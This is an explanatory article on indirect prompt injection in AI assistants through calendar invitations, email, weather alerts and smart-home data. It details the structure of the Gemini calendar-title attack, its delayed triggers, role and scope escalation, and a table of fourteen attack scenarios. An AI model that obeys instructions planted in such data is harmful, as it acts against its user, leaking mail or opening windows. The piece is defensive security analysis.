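# Prompt injection through calendars, email and smart-home data in AI assistants, and how to limit trust in such context

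## What assistant agents read besides the user's request

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) staged an attack on Gemini, Google's AI assistant, using their own accounts. A stranger sends the user a calendar invitation with instructions for the assistant in its title. When the user asks Gemini which meetings he has, the title goes into the model's input along with the rest of his calendar. He then types "thanks", and Gemini opens the windows of his flat.

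Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, an attack that changes what an assistant does by placing instructions in data it reads. The attacker's text in the invitation is called the payload. In this case, the attacker needed only an assistant that reads other people's text and can act, not a stolen password or a flaw in the calendar software.

### The assistant and its sources

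An assistant agent is a language model together with software that lets it read a user's data and act through tools. The model takes in text (in newer models also images and sound) and produces text. Nearly everything else falls to the harness, the software around the model. The harness assembles the prompt, meaning the whole input for one call to the model, and it carries out the model's tool calls, which are structured requests such as "send this email" or "open this window". Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined twelve widely used harnesses and put the basic loop into two equations:

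$$T_i = M(C_i; \mathcal{T})$$

$$C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \mathrm{exec}(T_i; \mathcal{E})$$

In each round, the model receives the current context and the available tools, and it selects tool calls. The harness executes those calls in the user's accounts, phone or house and adds all or part of the results to the context for the next round. A sentence from an invitation can therefore still be in the context several turns later, when the user has moved on, so thanking the assistant could trigger a tool call that operates the window.

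A context provider is a component that supplies data from one source, such as a calendar or a home-automation hub. Each unit of that data, such as an event, an email, a forecast or the state of a lamp, is a context item. Ambient context is information about the user's situation that reaches the prompt without the user writing or selecting it for this request. The man in the example chose his calendar as a source, but he did not choose the stranger's event and may not have known it was there.

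Several products now have standing access to users' email, calendars and smart-home devices. According to Google's help page on connected apps, Gemini can, with the user's permission, summarise Gmail messages, create calendar events, make calls, send messages, and control smart-home devices and phone settings. Gemini automatically uses an available app, so the user doesn't need to name one. In November 2026, Google connected Tasks in Gemini, a feature that acts on the user's behalf, more closely to Workspace, its suite of mail, calendar and documents (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*).

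Amazon's Alexa+ extracts appointments from emails and documents that the user uploads, and it adds them to the calendar. Amazon's *Introducing Alexa.com, a completely new way to interact with Alexa+* also shows controls for the thermostat, the security cameras and the door lock in the same window as the chat. Alexa+ can also send emails, according to Business Today's *Amazon Alexa+ launches in India with AI powered features*.

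Apple released its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, as a beta in September 2026 (iClarified, *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta*, 2026). The assistant searches emails, text messages, files, photos and notes, reads what is on the screen, and uses tools inside other apps. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* includes a sample request for a door code that a friend sent by text message, which is the kind of information an attacker might want.

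Microsoft 365 Copilot adds a model to Microsoft's office software, including mail and calendar. OpenClaw is a harness that users install themselves. It had more GitHub stars than any of the other eleven harnesses that Li and colleagues examined. It can search public hubs fairly autonomously for new skills, which are short instruction files written largely by the community. An OpenClaw user's prompt may therefore include a stranger's instructions by design, even if no attacker has sent an email.

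### Items on request and items unasked

Some items enter the prompt only when the user asks a question that requires them. For example, when the user asks "What are my next events?", the model issues a tool call and the harness returns the calendar entries. An attacker who relies on this route has to wait for a question that retrieves the malicious item. The wait is short for calendars and email, since people check both several times a day.

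The harness adds other items whether or not the user asks about them. *AI agents for the smart home*, a 2024 post from the open-source home-automation project Home Assistant, describes how a user can write the assistant's standing instructions as a template, which the software fills with live information about the house whenever it builds a prompt. If a household includes its device states in the template, the model receives them even with a question about a recipe. The post also describes an automation that runs without any question from the user. Whenever the song changes on a media player, the automation passes the player's state to a model, asks whether the song is country music, and skips it if so. Song and artist names come from whoever published the track, so an outsider's text can affect a device with no person involved, although the project points out that the stakes in this example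 are tiny.

Commercial assistants have moved in the same direction. In May 2026, Google introduced Gemini's Daily Brief, which compiles a morning digest from Gmail and Calendar, ranks the items and suggests what to do next (Android Central, *Google's new Gemini features*). By September it was free in the United States (Li, 2026, *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*, 9to5Google). Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature uses Workspace, Photos, Search data and YouTube history to personalise chats, and Google is gradually introducing a switch to turn it off for a single chat.

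Assistants may also start reading notifications. Android Central's *Now, Gemini might get proactive with timely, personalized 'suggestions'* relayed a finding from the Gemini app's code that Google was preparing suggestions based on notifications and whatever is on the screen. The finding came from strings in unreleased software, so it shows at most that Google intended to add the feature.

An attack through data the assistant reads without being asked does not depend on what the user requests, or on whether they request anything. It is also harder for the user to notice, because nothing in their request points to the source of the payload.

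The table sets out the main sources. Its last column lists typical actions, and a given product may offer more or fewer.

| Source | Who can write to it | Which fields hold free text | How it reaches the model | What the assistant can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | The user, people with editing rights, and outsiders who send invitations, if the user's settings admit them | Title, description, location | A calendar tool returns events after a question; a daily digest collects them unasked | Create, move or delete events; in the Gemini case, open a window |
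| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Subject, body, sender's display name, attachments | Search or summary on request; a daily digest unasked | Draft or send a reply, add an appointment |
| Notifications | Every app with permission to notify, and through messaging apps anyone who can message the user | Heading, message preview, sender's name | On request where the product allows it; unasked in features that react to new messages | Suggest a calendar entry, send a message |
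| Weather | The forecast service and the agencies whose warnings it passes on | Warning text, summary, place names | A tool result after a question, or a value in a home template | Give advice, adjust the heating through home tools |
| Home states | Devices, their makers' online services, whoever names the devices, publishers of the media that is playing | Device and room names, song and artist names | A template fills them into the prompt, or an automation passes on a change | Switch devices, skip a song |
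| Sound and screen | Anyone within earshot, a television, the author of whatever is on the display | The whole transcript, all visible text | A microphone picks up speech; the assistant reads the screen when the user asks about it | Use tools in apps, for example to send photos or move a meeting |

A device name can contain an instruction, but a temperature field that accepts only numbers can't, although its value can still be wrong. The last column depends mostly on which tools the harness offers, and much less on the source of the text. In the Gemini demonstration, for example, a calendar entry led to an action by a home-control tool.

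### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types text meant to override the developer's instructions, for instance to make a company's chatbot reveal its hidden prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim and the attacker does not take part in the conversation.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, they wrote, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. They demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools, their own test applications and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. In one case, the Bing sidebar in the Edge browser could read the page the user had open, and it followed instructions on that page that the user couldn't see.

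Their list of delivery routes still covers most of the table above. An attacker can plant text where a search will find it, email it to the user, or trick the user into pasting it. The attacker can also use a short first payload that makes the model fetch a longer one. A user who pastes an attacker's text is submitting something a stranger wrote, so who wrote the text matters more than who submitted it.

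Greshake and colleagues also anticipated attacks on personal assistants that read email, access private data and send messages. Such an assistant can send private data to an attacker (exfiltration) without further human help. It can also forward the payload to the user's contacts, whose assistants then read it, making the email a computer worm. The qualitative demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible on the systems of early 2023 but gave little indication of how often they would succeed.

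### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a vulnerable program passes it to the database, which runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command.

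Language models have no separate channels for instructions and data, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved items into one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model predicts each next token from everything before it. In the post's example, a recruitment tool scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it. No component enforces the rule that a CV is only to be scored.

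The user's task makes it even harder to separate instructions from data. A user who says "deal with Anna's email" wants the assistant to act on a request in that email, but a nearly identical request in the next email may come from an attacker. Whether the assistant should follow a request depends on who wrote it and what the user has delegated, and the model can't verify either from the text alone.

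Current models can separate trusted commands from untrusted data, but not reliably. Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, goes a bit too far in claiming that current systems have "no ability to separate trusted commands from untrusted data" and that no defence can block the attacks as a class. Developers train models to give priority to text under certain message roles, the ranks such as "system", "user" and "tool" that a harness attaches to each part of the prompt, and David C accepts that marking external text makes an attack harder. But this training only makes a model tend to follow those priorities, whereas a database engine separates commands from data every time. An attacker can keep rephrasing until the model fails, which matters when the assistant can open windows.

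### Orders and false facts

Someone who can write to a context item can insert an instruction, as in the invitation, or only a false statement. For example, an invitation may give the wrong address for a real meeting. A thermometer may report 35 degrees in a cold house, and if the user has told the assistant to open the windows when it gets hot, the assistant will open them.

Perfectly separating instructions from data would stop injected commands, which work because the model treats data as an instruction. False statements would still work, because a model that correctly treats them as data can still draw a reasonable conclusion from a bad premise. Knowing where a reading came from, or having a second source to compare it with, helps against false statements.

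An injected instruction is easily confused with false information because following it can leave the user misinformed. Greshake and colleagues describe injected prompts that make an assistant summarise other people's emails wrongly or hide particular sources. These attacks are still instructions, because the injected text contains a command to the model. The content of the item is a better guide to the type of attack than the assistant's output.

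Injected instructions can also work when every stated fact is true. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* on proactive agents, which use context to offer help without being asked each time. Their attacker is a provider who controls only the text attached to its own product and knows nothing about the user. The provider keeps the product records accurate but adds instructions telling the agent to keep the product in focus, connect it with whatever the agent knows about the user, and offer further help with it.

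The experiment ran 144 test cases per condition, with GPT-5 as the assistant and six models playing the user. Compared with neutral text, the full set of directions raised the share of cases in which the simulated user chose the product by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three test environments, averaged over the six user models. Simulated users may give in more easily than people do, so these figures should not be applied to real customers. The size of the effect hardly matters for the distinction between orders and false facts. Checking the product records against reality would have found no errors, even though the agent was working for the seller.

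Some payloads mix false claims with orders, such as a false statement in a calendar title that the user has already approved an action. This counts as an order because it works only if the model accepts that a calendar title can contain the user's wishes.

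## How context items enter the prompt and lose their origin

If a calendar event's title claims that the user has approved something, the claim is easy to check in the calendar, because the calendar service records which account created the event. If that account belongs to a stranger, the claim is worthless. The model usually can't make this check, because the harness has already turned the event into a line of text without its origin. The loss is unintentional and happens mostly because the harness keeps only what helps to answer the question.

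### From record to prompt

To assemble a prompt, a harness collects items, selects some of them, converts them to text, assigns the text a message role and joins everything. Products merge or reorder these steps but do much the same work.

The harness collects items using access that the user granted. The mail or calendar server checks that the request comes from the user's account, which identifies who is reading the items but not who wrote them. A stranger's email and the user's own note come back over the same authorised connection. The server also records how each email arrived, including the results of its checks on the sender, but a connector that keeps only the sender, subject, date and body discards those results.

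The harness then selects what looks relevant, such as today's events, the best search hits or the devices the household has made available. An attacker can write text to fit any of these criteria. This step may also drop an item's status, so a meeting the user accepted and an invitation they never answered both appear as "today's events".

Researchers describe the task in the same way. Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, a study from Amazon's Alexa group of how well slimmed-down models control a home, define each test case as

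$$X = \{u, H, A\}$$

where $u$ is the user's request, $H$ the home context and $A$ the set of available device actions. $H$ contains the devices, their capabilities and the current states. That is enough for measuring whether a model dims the right lamp. But $H$ has no component for who named a device or reported a state, so a model can get a perfect score without taking origin into account.

Converting items to text loses more information about their origin. A calendar event has separate fields for its title, time, place and organiser, so a program can read the organiser field whatever the title contains. A converter might write out only the title, time and place. Including the organiser helps a little, but an attacker can type "organised by" and the user's name into the title, which looks the same as the real field once both are plain text.

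OpenAI has five message roles, and Li and colleagues give their order of priority, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Google's interface has a separate field for system instructions, and a tool's result typically travels inside an object with the user role. Anthropic's interface has user and assistant messages, with separate places for system text and tool results. Neither Google nor Anthropic publishes a full ranking like OpenAI's, so the order that Li and colleagues use for them is partly a reconstruction. Anthropic does say in its documentation that system instructions take precedence, and it recommends putting untrusted content in tool results.

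A role applies to a whole message, so if a calendar tool returns twenty events written by twelve people in one message, all twenty get the same rank. The role depends on how the text arrived, not on who wrote it. An invitation is "tool" text because a tool fetched it, but the same words would be "system" text if a template had inserted them into the standing instructions.

Finally, the harness joins the parts into one sequence. Almost all the harnesses Li and colleagues examined mark the parts with tags, for instance around a list of skills. These tags are ordinary text, so an item that contains a matching closing tag can seem to end its section early.

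In the next round, the model's answer goes back into the context under the assistant role. If the assistant has just read out an invitation's title, the context now contains that title twice, once as tool text and once as assistant text. OpenAI's order ranks assistant text above tool text, so an ordinary summary gives a stranger's words a higher rank even when the harness has no flaw.

### Text that moves up and text that stays

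Li and colleagues have a model for this kind of movement. They treat each context source, meaning any file, tool or setting from which a harness takes text, as a triple:

$$S_k = (s_k, \rho_k, \sigma_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is the content, $\rho_k$ the role under which it enters, and $\sigma_k$ its scope, which is how widely and how long the harness goes on using it. Text with session scope disappears when the agent stops. Project scope covers later sessions in the same folder, and user scope covers everything the person does with the agent on that computer:

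$$\sigma_{\text{user}} > \sigma_{\text{project}} > \sigma_{\text{session}}$$

An escalation happens when text from an attacker's source $S_j$ turns up, unchanged or nearly so ($s_j \simeq s_k$), in a source $S_k$ with more privilege. The paper distinguishes two kinds:

$$\text{message-role escalation:}\quad \rho_j < \rho_k \ \text{ and } \ s_j \simeq s_k$$

$$\text{cross-scope escalation:}\quad \sigma_j < \sigma_k \ \text{ and } \ s_j \simeq s_k$$

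Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an example of the change in role. When it starts in a project, it puts the five latest commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to their changes, under the system role. An outsider who proposes a change writes its commit message. A maintainer who asks the agent to review the proposal may find the code harmless, but the message has already entered the prompt under the system role, which has the highest priority.

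To show how an attack can raise scope, Li and colleagues targeted Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Deep in a project, they hid a file with an instruction for the model to save a text to the user's global memory. In their scenario, a cautious user downloads the project and opens it in a sandbox, which is meant to keep the agent inside the project folder. But the memory tool writes outside the sandbox, so the text loads into every later session, even after the user deletes the project. It also enters those sessions under the system role, so the attack raises both role and scope.

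A personal assistant with a memory has, in principle, the same vulnerability. A tool result containing an invitation lasts for one conversation. But if the model writes part of the invitation into its notes on the user's preferences, that note remains after the user deletes the event, and in later conversations it looks like something the user once asked for.

The triple does not record who wrote an item. Two tool results, one written by a colleague and one by a stranger, differ only in their content $s$. The model can describe how text gains privilege, but a harness that kept every item at its original role and scope would still treat the colleague's text and the stranger's text alike.

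To see how common these paths are, Li and colleagues analysed the twelve harnesses with a tool that used GPT-5.5 to read the source code and list every source of context. It found 463. The tool set aside 161, mostly because nobody could put arbitrary text into them, and failed to build a working test for another 20. It planted a random string in each remaining source, ran the harness and searched the outgoing requests for the string. All 282 strings reached the model, and the requests showed each one's role. The tool also determined each source's scope by launching each harness twice in one folder and once in another.

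The measurement shows that text in these 282 sources reaches the model. It doesn't show that an outsider can put text there, although the paper's introduction calls the sources vulnerable. For example, 97 are settings in configuration files, which an outsider can usually change only by getting the agent to do it or by supplying the project folder.

Of the 282 sources, 183 entered under the system role, 60 as user text, 9 as assistant text and only 30 as tool results. These figures count each source once, regardless of how much text it adds, and an agent may read one settings file at the start and hundreds of tool results afterwards. The harnesses Codex and Claude Code load a project's instruction files as user text, whereas Cline, OpenClaw and several others load comparable files as system text.

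Of the sixteen attack vectors the paper lists, seven concern the places where a harness looks for text, two concern tags, and seven concern the rules by which a harness prefers, replaces or executes what it finds. To test escalation, the tool paired each lower-privileged source with every higher-privileged one in the same harness, which gave 1,761 paths. It put an instruction into the lower source and checked whether the agent copied it into the higher one. Then it deleted the original and restarted the agent with an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5, the instruction reached the higher source and loaded after the restart on 1,315 paths, and the agent followed it on 1,034 of them. The results with GPT-5.4 mini were nearly the same.

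Li and colleagues call the number of confirmed paths a lower bound, because a human attacker would write better instructions than their template. I am less sure this holds for serious harm, because the planted instructions were harmless, such as running a "hello world" script, so the models had little reason to refuse.

Nearly all of the twelve are coding agents, and the method needs source code, so it couldn't be used on Gemini's app, Alexa+ or Siri AI. OpenClaw is the closest to a personal assistant. It had the most verified sources, 41, of which 33 entered as system text. With GPT-5.5, the attack worked on 222 of its 468 paths. It's hard to tell how far this applies to the commercial assistants, because their makers don't publish how they assemble context. Li and colleagues want vendors to publish a "context manifest" that lists every source with its role, its scope and the rules for loading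 it.

### Which names and states reach the model in Home Assistant

Home Assistant's code is public, so readers can trace which household text reaches the model. In Home Assistant, an entity is a single sensor, device or function, such as one lamp. According to Home Assistant's *State and state object*, an entity's state is its main value ("on", or 21.5 for a thermometer), and its attributes hold extra information such as brightness.

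Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) explains that the built-in assistant, Assist, handles commands like "Turn on the kitchen light" itself by default. It passes a request to a model only when it can't understand it, such as "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" The model therefore gets the vague requests, which leave the most to its judgement and give text from other sources the most room to influence the result.

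The household decides which entities the assistant can see, using a switch for each. In the forum post *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)*, one user reported that more than 300 were exposed by default, so many that the model recited the list when he asked it something. This is only one person's report, but it shows that an entity can be exposed without anyone having chosen it.

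In the code around a draft change of May 2026, Home Assistant gives the model a block headed "Static Context" that lists each exposed entity's names, domain (the kind of thing it is) and areas. The entry for a test lamp consists of the name "Kitchen Light", the domain "light" and the area "Kitchen". Home Assistant writes the list in YAML, a plain-text format of keys and values, and provides a separate tool for fetching live states.

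The missing states can cause problems. In March 2026, a user described in *LLM Static Context* how he asked for the living-room light to be 20% brighter. The model had the lamp's name and room but not its brightness, so the results were more or less random.

Earlier versions did put the states in. In a copy of the code from around November 2024, Home Assistant added each entity's state and some of its attributes to the same prompt. A version from early 2025, for connections to outside AI apps, left them out. A comment in the code of Home Assistant gives the reason: keeping the states up to date might put unnecessary load on the system, and actions don't depend on the current state. (The man with the living-room light might disagree.)

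The change had an uneven side effect on security. A Home Assistant conversation log opens with a system message and gives tool results a separate, lower-ranked role. States, which are mostly numbers and short words, have moved to the tool results, while names, which can contain any text, have stayed in the system prompt as part of the static list. The 2024 code also inserts the name of the user's room into a system-level instruction about which area general commands should apply to. The household usually chooses these names, but not always.

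Text can also enter the prompt through scripts, which are sequences of actions that the user has saved. The model receives a script as a tool with a free-text description. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* advises users to write this description like instructions to a capable assistant who has no other context. The script's result also goes back to the model, so if the script fetches a web page, text written by the page's author enters the prompt.

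An integration, a software module that connects Home Assistant to a brand or service, can supply instructions too. According to the developer documentation of Home Assistant, it does this in four steps:

1. The integration includes a file with a function for contributing tools.
2. Home Assistant calls the function whenever a request to the model needs its tools.
3. The function receives details of the request, such as the language and the device the user spoke to.
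4. It returns its tools and, if the developer wants, a prompt fragment that goes to the model with them.

Because the function runs again each time, its output can vary with the request, so inspecting the fragment once may not reveal everything it can contain. At installation, the fragment has a known author whom the household has chosen to trust with at least some of its devices, but in the assembled prompt it appears as a few more lines of instructions.

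Home Assistant can also send these instructions outside the home, because it can make its tools available to apps such as ChatGPT and Claude. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes a default prompt containing the instructions of every tool set offered. Unless the user changes the settings, a new connection offers all sets, including those that integrations add later. A user who connects ChatGPT and later installs an integration will therefore also offer ChatGPT the instructions of that integration's developer. Home Assistant does require an administrator account for this, and Claude asks for permission before it uses a tool unless the user has switched that off.

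None of these interfaces has a field for an item's origin. Home Assistant's request details consist of the agent that handles the request, its execution context, the language, the assistant's name and the device. A tool's result has two fields, one for the data and one for whether the call failed. A developer can put an author's name in the data, but no other part of the software will recognize or interpret it.

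### Model Context Protocol metadata

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, would be the obvious place for such a field. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and many harnesses now use it to connect to their context providers.

The specification's June 2025 revision lets a server attach three annotations to a piece of content: the intended audience (the user, the assistant or both), a priority between 0 and 1, and the date of the last change. None identifies the author or indicates how far to trust the text. Two companies could agree to record authorship in the protocol's open slot for extra metadata, but other harnesses couldn't interpret it.

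Tools also have annotations. Home Assistant's documentation lists four that match the protocol's: whether a tool only reads, whether it can change or remove something, whether repeating a call has a further effect, and whether it reaches outside the system. If a developer declares nothing, Home Assistant assumes the least safe answer to each. The protocol treats these annotations as hints that clients should not rely on unless they trust the server. Home Assistant users can still use them to restrict an outside app to tools marked as read-only, although this option is off by default.

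The annotation for whether a tool reaches outside comes closest to a warning about origin, since such a tool may return text written by strangers. But it applies to the tool as a whole, so a calendar tool gets the same mark whether it fetches the user's dentist appointment or an attacker's invitation. The protocol has since moved to a version dated July 2026. Home Assistant's list covers tools, not the items they return, so it doesn't show whether the new version has a field for an item's author.

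### What the sources' own formats prove

Most sources do have some evidence of origin before the harness flattens it. How much depends on the format.

Calendar programs exchange events in iCalendar, a text format whose organiser field contains an address and, optionally, a display name. Whoever creates the file fills in this field, and the format contains no proof that the address is genuine. If the invitation arrives by email, the recipient's software has to rely on the email's authentication. A calendar service may have more information when both parties have accounts with it. Google's Calendar API, for example, returns the event's creator as well as its organiser. These fields only identify accounts and don't show who wrote text pasted into the description.

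Email has three widely used checks:

- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain publish which servers may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the domain in the return address used for delivery, which the reader normally doesn't see.
- **DKIM** adds a digital signature by a domain. A valid signature shows that this domain took responsibility for the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.
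- **DMARC** connects these results to the address that the reader does see. It passes if SPF or DKIM has succeeded for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line.

A stranger with his own domain or a free mailbox can pass all three checks. They make it hard for him to pose as somebody at the user's company, but they don't stop him from writing to the user. They also don't cover the display name, so he can call himself whatever he likes. If a colleague forwards the stranger's message, the checks apply to the colleague's domain, even though the message contains the stranger's text. Receiving servers commonly record the results in a header, so a harness could keep them.

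A weather feed usually arrives over TLS, the encryption behind secure websites. The harness checks a certificate for the server's domain name, and the encryption prevents others from altering the data on the way. But many services pass on official warnings, and TLS protects those only on the last stretch, from the service to the harness. Agencies often issue these warnings in the Common Alerting Protocol, which has a free-text field called "instruction" for what people in the area should do. A genuine warning can therefore include an instruction to close the windows. The agency meant it for residents, but some residents' assistants can now carry it out.

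Matter, a standard for smart-home devices, uses certificates to identify hardware. During set-up, a device presents a certificate that traces back to its manufacturer and shows that it is a certified product. It then receives a second certificate specific to the home, which it uses to identify itself in later connections. The controller can therefore verify that a reading came from the hall thermostat, but not that the reading is correct. The certificates also don't authenticate the device's label, which is text that someone typed.

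These checks authenticate a domain, a server, a device or, for the calendar service, an account. None of them establishes that the text is allowed to instruct an assistant. The designers had no reason to include this, because they expected people to read the free text. Such a check would also be hard to add, since a mail server can't certify what the recipient has delegated to an assistant.

### A morning briefing

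Suppose a user says to his assistant agent: "Brief me on today and get the house ready." The agent can read his calendar and email, fetch the weather, send messages and control the house. The first half of the request needs only reading. The second half leaves it to the model to work out what "ready" means from whatever it has read. The harness collects five items:

| Item | Content | Who wrote it | What the source can establish |
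|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own event | Dentist at 09:00 | The user | His account created the event |
| An invitation | "Project catch-up" at 14:00, with a payload in the description | A stranger | The organiser's address, and that the user hasn't answered |
| An email | The budget meeting is now at 11:00, and he should bring a signed form | Anna, a colleague | DMARC passed for her company's domain |
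| A forecast with an alert | 6 degrees, strong gusts from noon, advice to close windows | The weather service, and an agency for the alert | TLS connected the harness to the service's server |
| Device states | Hall thermostat at 17, bedroom window open, kitchen blind closed | Sensors, with names chosen by the household | Matter certificates identify the devices |

After conversion and joining, the text might look like this, with a harmless placeholder for the payload:

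```text
Help the user with his day and his home. Use the tools where needed.
Devices: Hall Thermostat (hall), Bedroom Window (bedroom), Kitchen Blind (kitchen)
Brief me on today and get the house ready.
09:00 Dentist, High Street
14:00 Project catch-up. [ATTACKER'S TEXT]
Anna: The budget meeting is now at 11:00. Please bring the signed form.
6 degrees. Strong gusts from noon. Close all windows and secure loose objects.
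Hall Thermostat: 17. Bedroom Window: open. Kitchen Blind: closed.
```

The prompt contains nothing from the table's last column. The user's request is the third of eight lines, though its role still distinguishes it from the rest. In OpenAI's scheme, the instructions and the device list could be system text, the request user text, and the last five lines tool text. The user's own appointment would then have the same rank as the stranger's invitation, and both would be in the same tool message.

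Three of the tool items may contain instructions. The user probably wants to hear about Anna's form and would be glad if the assistant closed the bedroom window before the wind picks up, but he doesn't want it to do anything just because the stranger asked. The assistant can't reliably tell these cases apart by their wording. If it ignored every instruction in a tool result, the stranger couldn't use it to control the window, but it would also ignore the warning about the gusts.

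A householder could easily state a rule, such as that strangers who send invitations may not operate the windows. The harness can't apply that rule to these eight lines because they no longer show which words came from a stranger. It would need provenance, a record of where each item came from, who could write it and how that was verified. It would also have to keep this record outside the text, where the attacker can't alter it.

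## Calendar invitations as carriers of instructions

In early 2025, Nassi and colleagues tested how far a stranger's calendar invitation could steer Gemini when the invitation appeared in the prompt alongside the user's own appointments. One of their fourteen scenarios was opening a window. They reported their findings to Google that February and, according to Android Authority, presented them at the Black Hat security conference in August.

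The study assumes an attacker who has a laptop, knows the victim's email address and is not an expert in attacking AI models. The attacker could be a burglar who wants a window open or a marketer who wants to sell something. It could also be someone close to the victim, such as a boss or spouse who wants to know where the victim is, or a colleague who wants to read the victim's email.

### How an invitation gets onto the calendar

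A malicious invitation can steer Gemini only if the calendar tool returns it, so the attack depends on a setting that many people have probably never looked at. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*, a help page, describes three options:

- "From everyone": Google Calendar adds every invitation that comes directly to the user's address.
- "Only if the sender is known": it adds invitations from the user's contacts, people in the same organisation and anyone the user has interacted with before. Other invitations arrive only as emails.
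- "When I respond to the invitation in email": it adds an event only after the user has replied.

To change the setting, the user opens Google Calendar on a computer, goes to "Event settings" and picks an option under "Add invitations to my calendar". The change applies only to new invitations, so the user still has to delete any malicious event already on the calendar.

It is hard to tell which option a given user starts with without checking their settings. Google (2021) left the reply-only option off by default, and the known-senders option followed in Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022). A thenote.app summary of an August 2026 Google announcement lists "From everyone" as the default. According to Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, the default is to add events only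 from people the user has dealt with. Both may be right, since Figueiredo writes in *Google Calendar "Unknown senders" email invitations* that the stricter setting is on by default for some users. The August 2026 change also lets administrators of company accounts remove options, whereas before they could only set the default.

In March 2026, Brown University changed its users' Google Calendar invitation setting from "From everyone" to known senders. Grossi (2026), in *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*, explains that scammers were putting fake events directly onto people's calendars, with links to phishing pages in the descriptions, and that these events got past the university's email filters. Criminals already use this delivery route, but the events Grossi describes are meant to get people to click a link. Neither Grossi nor Nassi and colleagues report a case in which a criminal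 used an invitation to give an assistant instructions.

The stricter settings keep out strangers, but they do little against a spouse, boss or colleague, who is almost certainly a known sender. A stranger may be able to become a known sender too, for instance by asking an innocent question and getting a reply. Nassi and colleagues add that Google warns users the known-senders option might reveal to people that they aren't in the user's contacts, which could discourage some users from choosing it.

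An invitation that the calendar doesn't accept still arrives as an email, where the assistant can read it. The study's attacks through email subjects show that this route works. Even the reply-only option relies on what the user knows when accepting an invitation, and the organiser can edit the event afterwards. Users can also block an organiser, but they have to notice the first invitation to do so, and according to Google, existing invitations from that person remain on the calendar.

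### From an event title to an open window

Gemini consisted of several agents when Nassi and colleagues attacked it. One model, the orchestrator, responded to the user, planned the work and started specialised agents, each with tools for one service, such as the calendar, email or the smart home. In the window attack, the calendar agent returned the user's events to the orchestrator, including the malicious title. Gemini answered the user's question without opening the windows. When the user then typed "thanks", the orchestrator processed the conversation again, followed the instruction in the title and started the home agent.

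Most of the titles had a similar structure. They began with text that imitated the end of a list of events, followed by a claim that the user had asked Gemini to take on a new role, an instruction to wait for a keyword and a description of the action. They ended with an imitation of a marker that introduces the user's own words. Several also contained a tool call written out in code. The study doesn't report tests with individual parts left out, so it is unclear which parts mattered.

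The instruction to wait is a delayed trigger, which postpones the action until the user makes a harmless remark. For the windows, the trigger was any of four polite replies, including "thanks" and "great". For the title used to delete calendar events, it was any English word of more than two letters, so almost any reply would work.

The attack bypassed two of Google's safeguards without violating either. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the calendar agent couldn't call the home agent. Each agent's context was also private, and the orchestrator saw only the agent's output. But the calendar agent's output was a list of events, which had to include titles because the user had asked for them. The attacker's title therefore reached the orchestrator as part of a correct answer, and the orchestrator then started the home agent, as it was allowed to do.

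This kind of isolation would stop a payload that had to reach the home agent directly from the calendar agent. To stop a payload in the output, Google would have had to restrict the output's contents, for example to meeting times, but an assistant that can't tell users what their meetings are called would be of little use.

The delay got the attack past the safeguard against one agent setting off another. The first request needed only the calendar agent, so no other agent ran. The user's thanks began a new turn, in which the orchestrator could choose an agent again. A check that examined only this turn would find nothing suspicious, because the latest message came from the user and no outside data had just arrived. To link the thanks to the window command, the harness would have to track that a stranger's text had entered the conversation earlier.

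Nassi and colleagues call this a half-click attack because the victim only has to do something they do anyway. That description probably overstates the exposure of many users, who check their meetings by looking at the calendar instead of asking Gemini.

### Fourteen scenarios in five classes

The study groups its scenarios by how far the attack reaches beyond the calendar. Short-term context poisoning affects the current conversation and is the first step in all the other attacks. Long-term memory poisoning writes the attacker's text into Gemini's saved information about the user, where it can influence later conversations. In tool misuse, the agent that fetched the payload also carries out the attack. Automatic agent invocation triggers a different agent, as in the windows example, and automatic app invocation opens another app on the phone.

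| Class | Scenario | Basis in the study | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive reply | Demonstration | Moderate | High |
| | Spam | Demonstration | Minor | Medium |
| | Phishing | Argued from the spam case | Critical | Very high |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Another researcher's demonstration | Negligible | Low |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding events | Demonstration | Minor | Medium |
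| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows | Demonstration | Critical | Critical |
| | Switching on the boiler | Demonstration | Moderate | High |
| | Switching on lights | Demonstration | Moderate | High |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file | Demonstration | Minor | Medium |
| | Locating the user | Demonstration | Moderate | High |
| | Streaming video of the user | Demonstration | Critical | Critical |
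| | Leaking meeting titles | Demonstration | Severe | Very high |
| | Leaking emails | Demonstration | Critical | Critical |
| | Computer worm | Argued from the email case | Critical | Critical |

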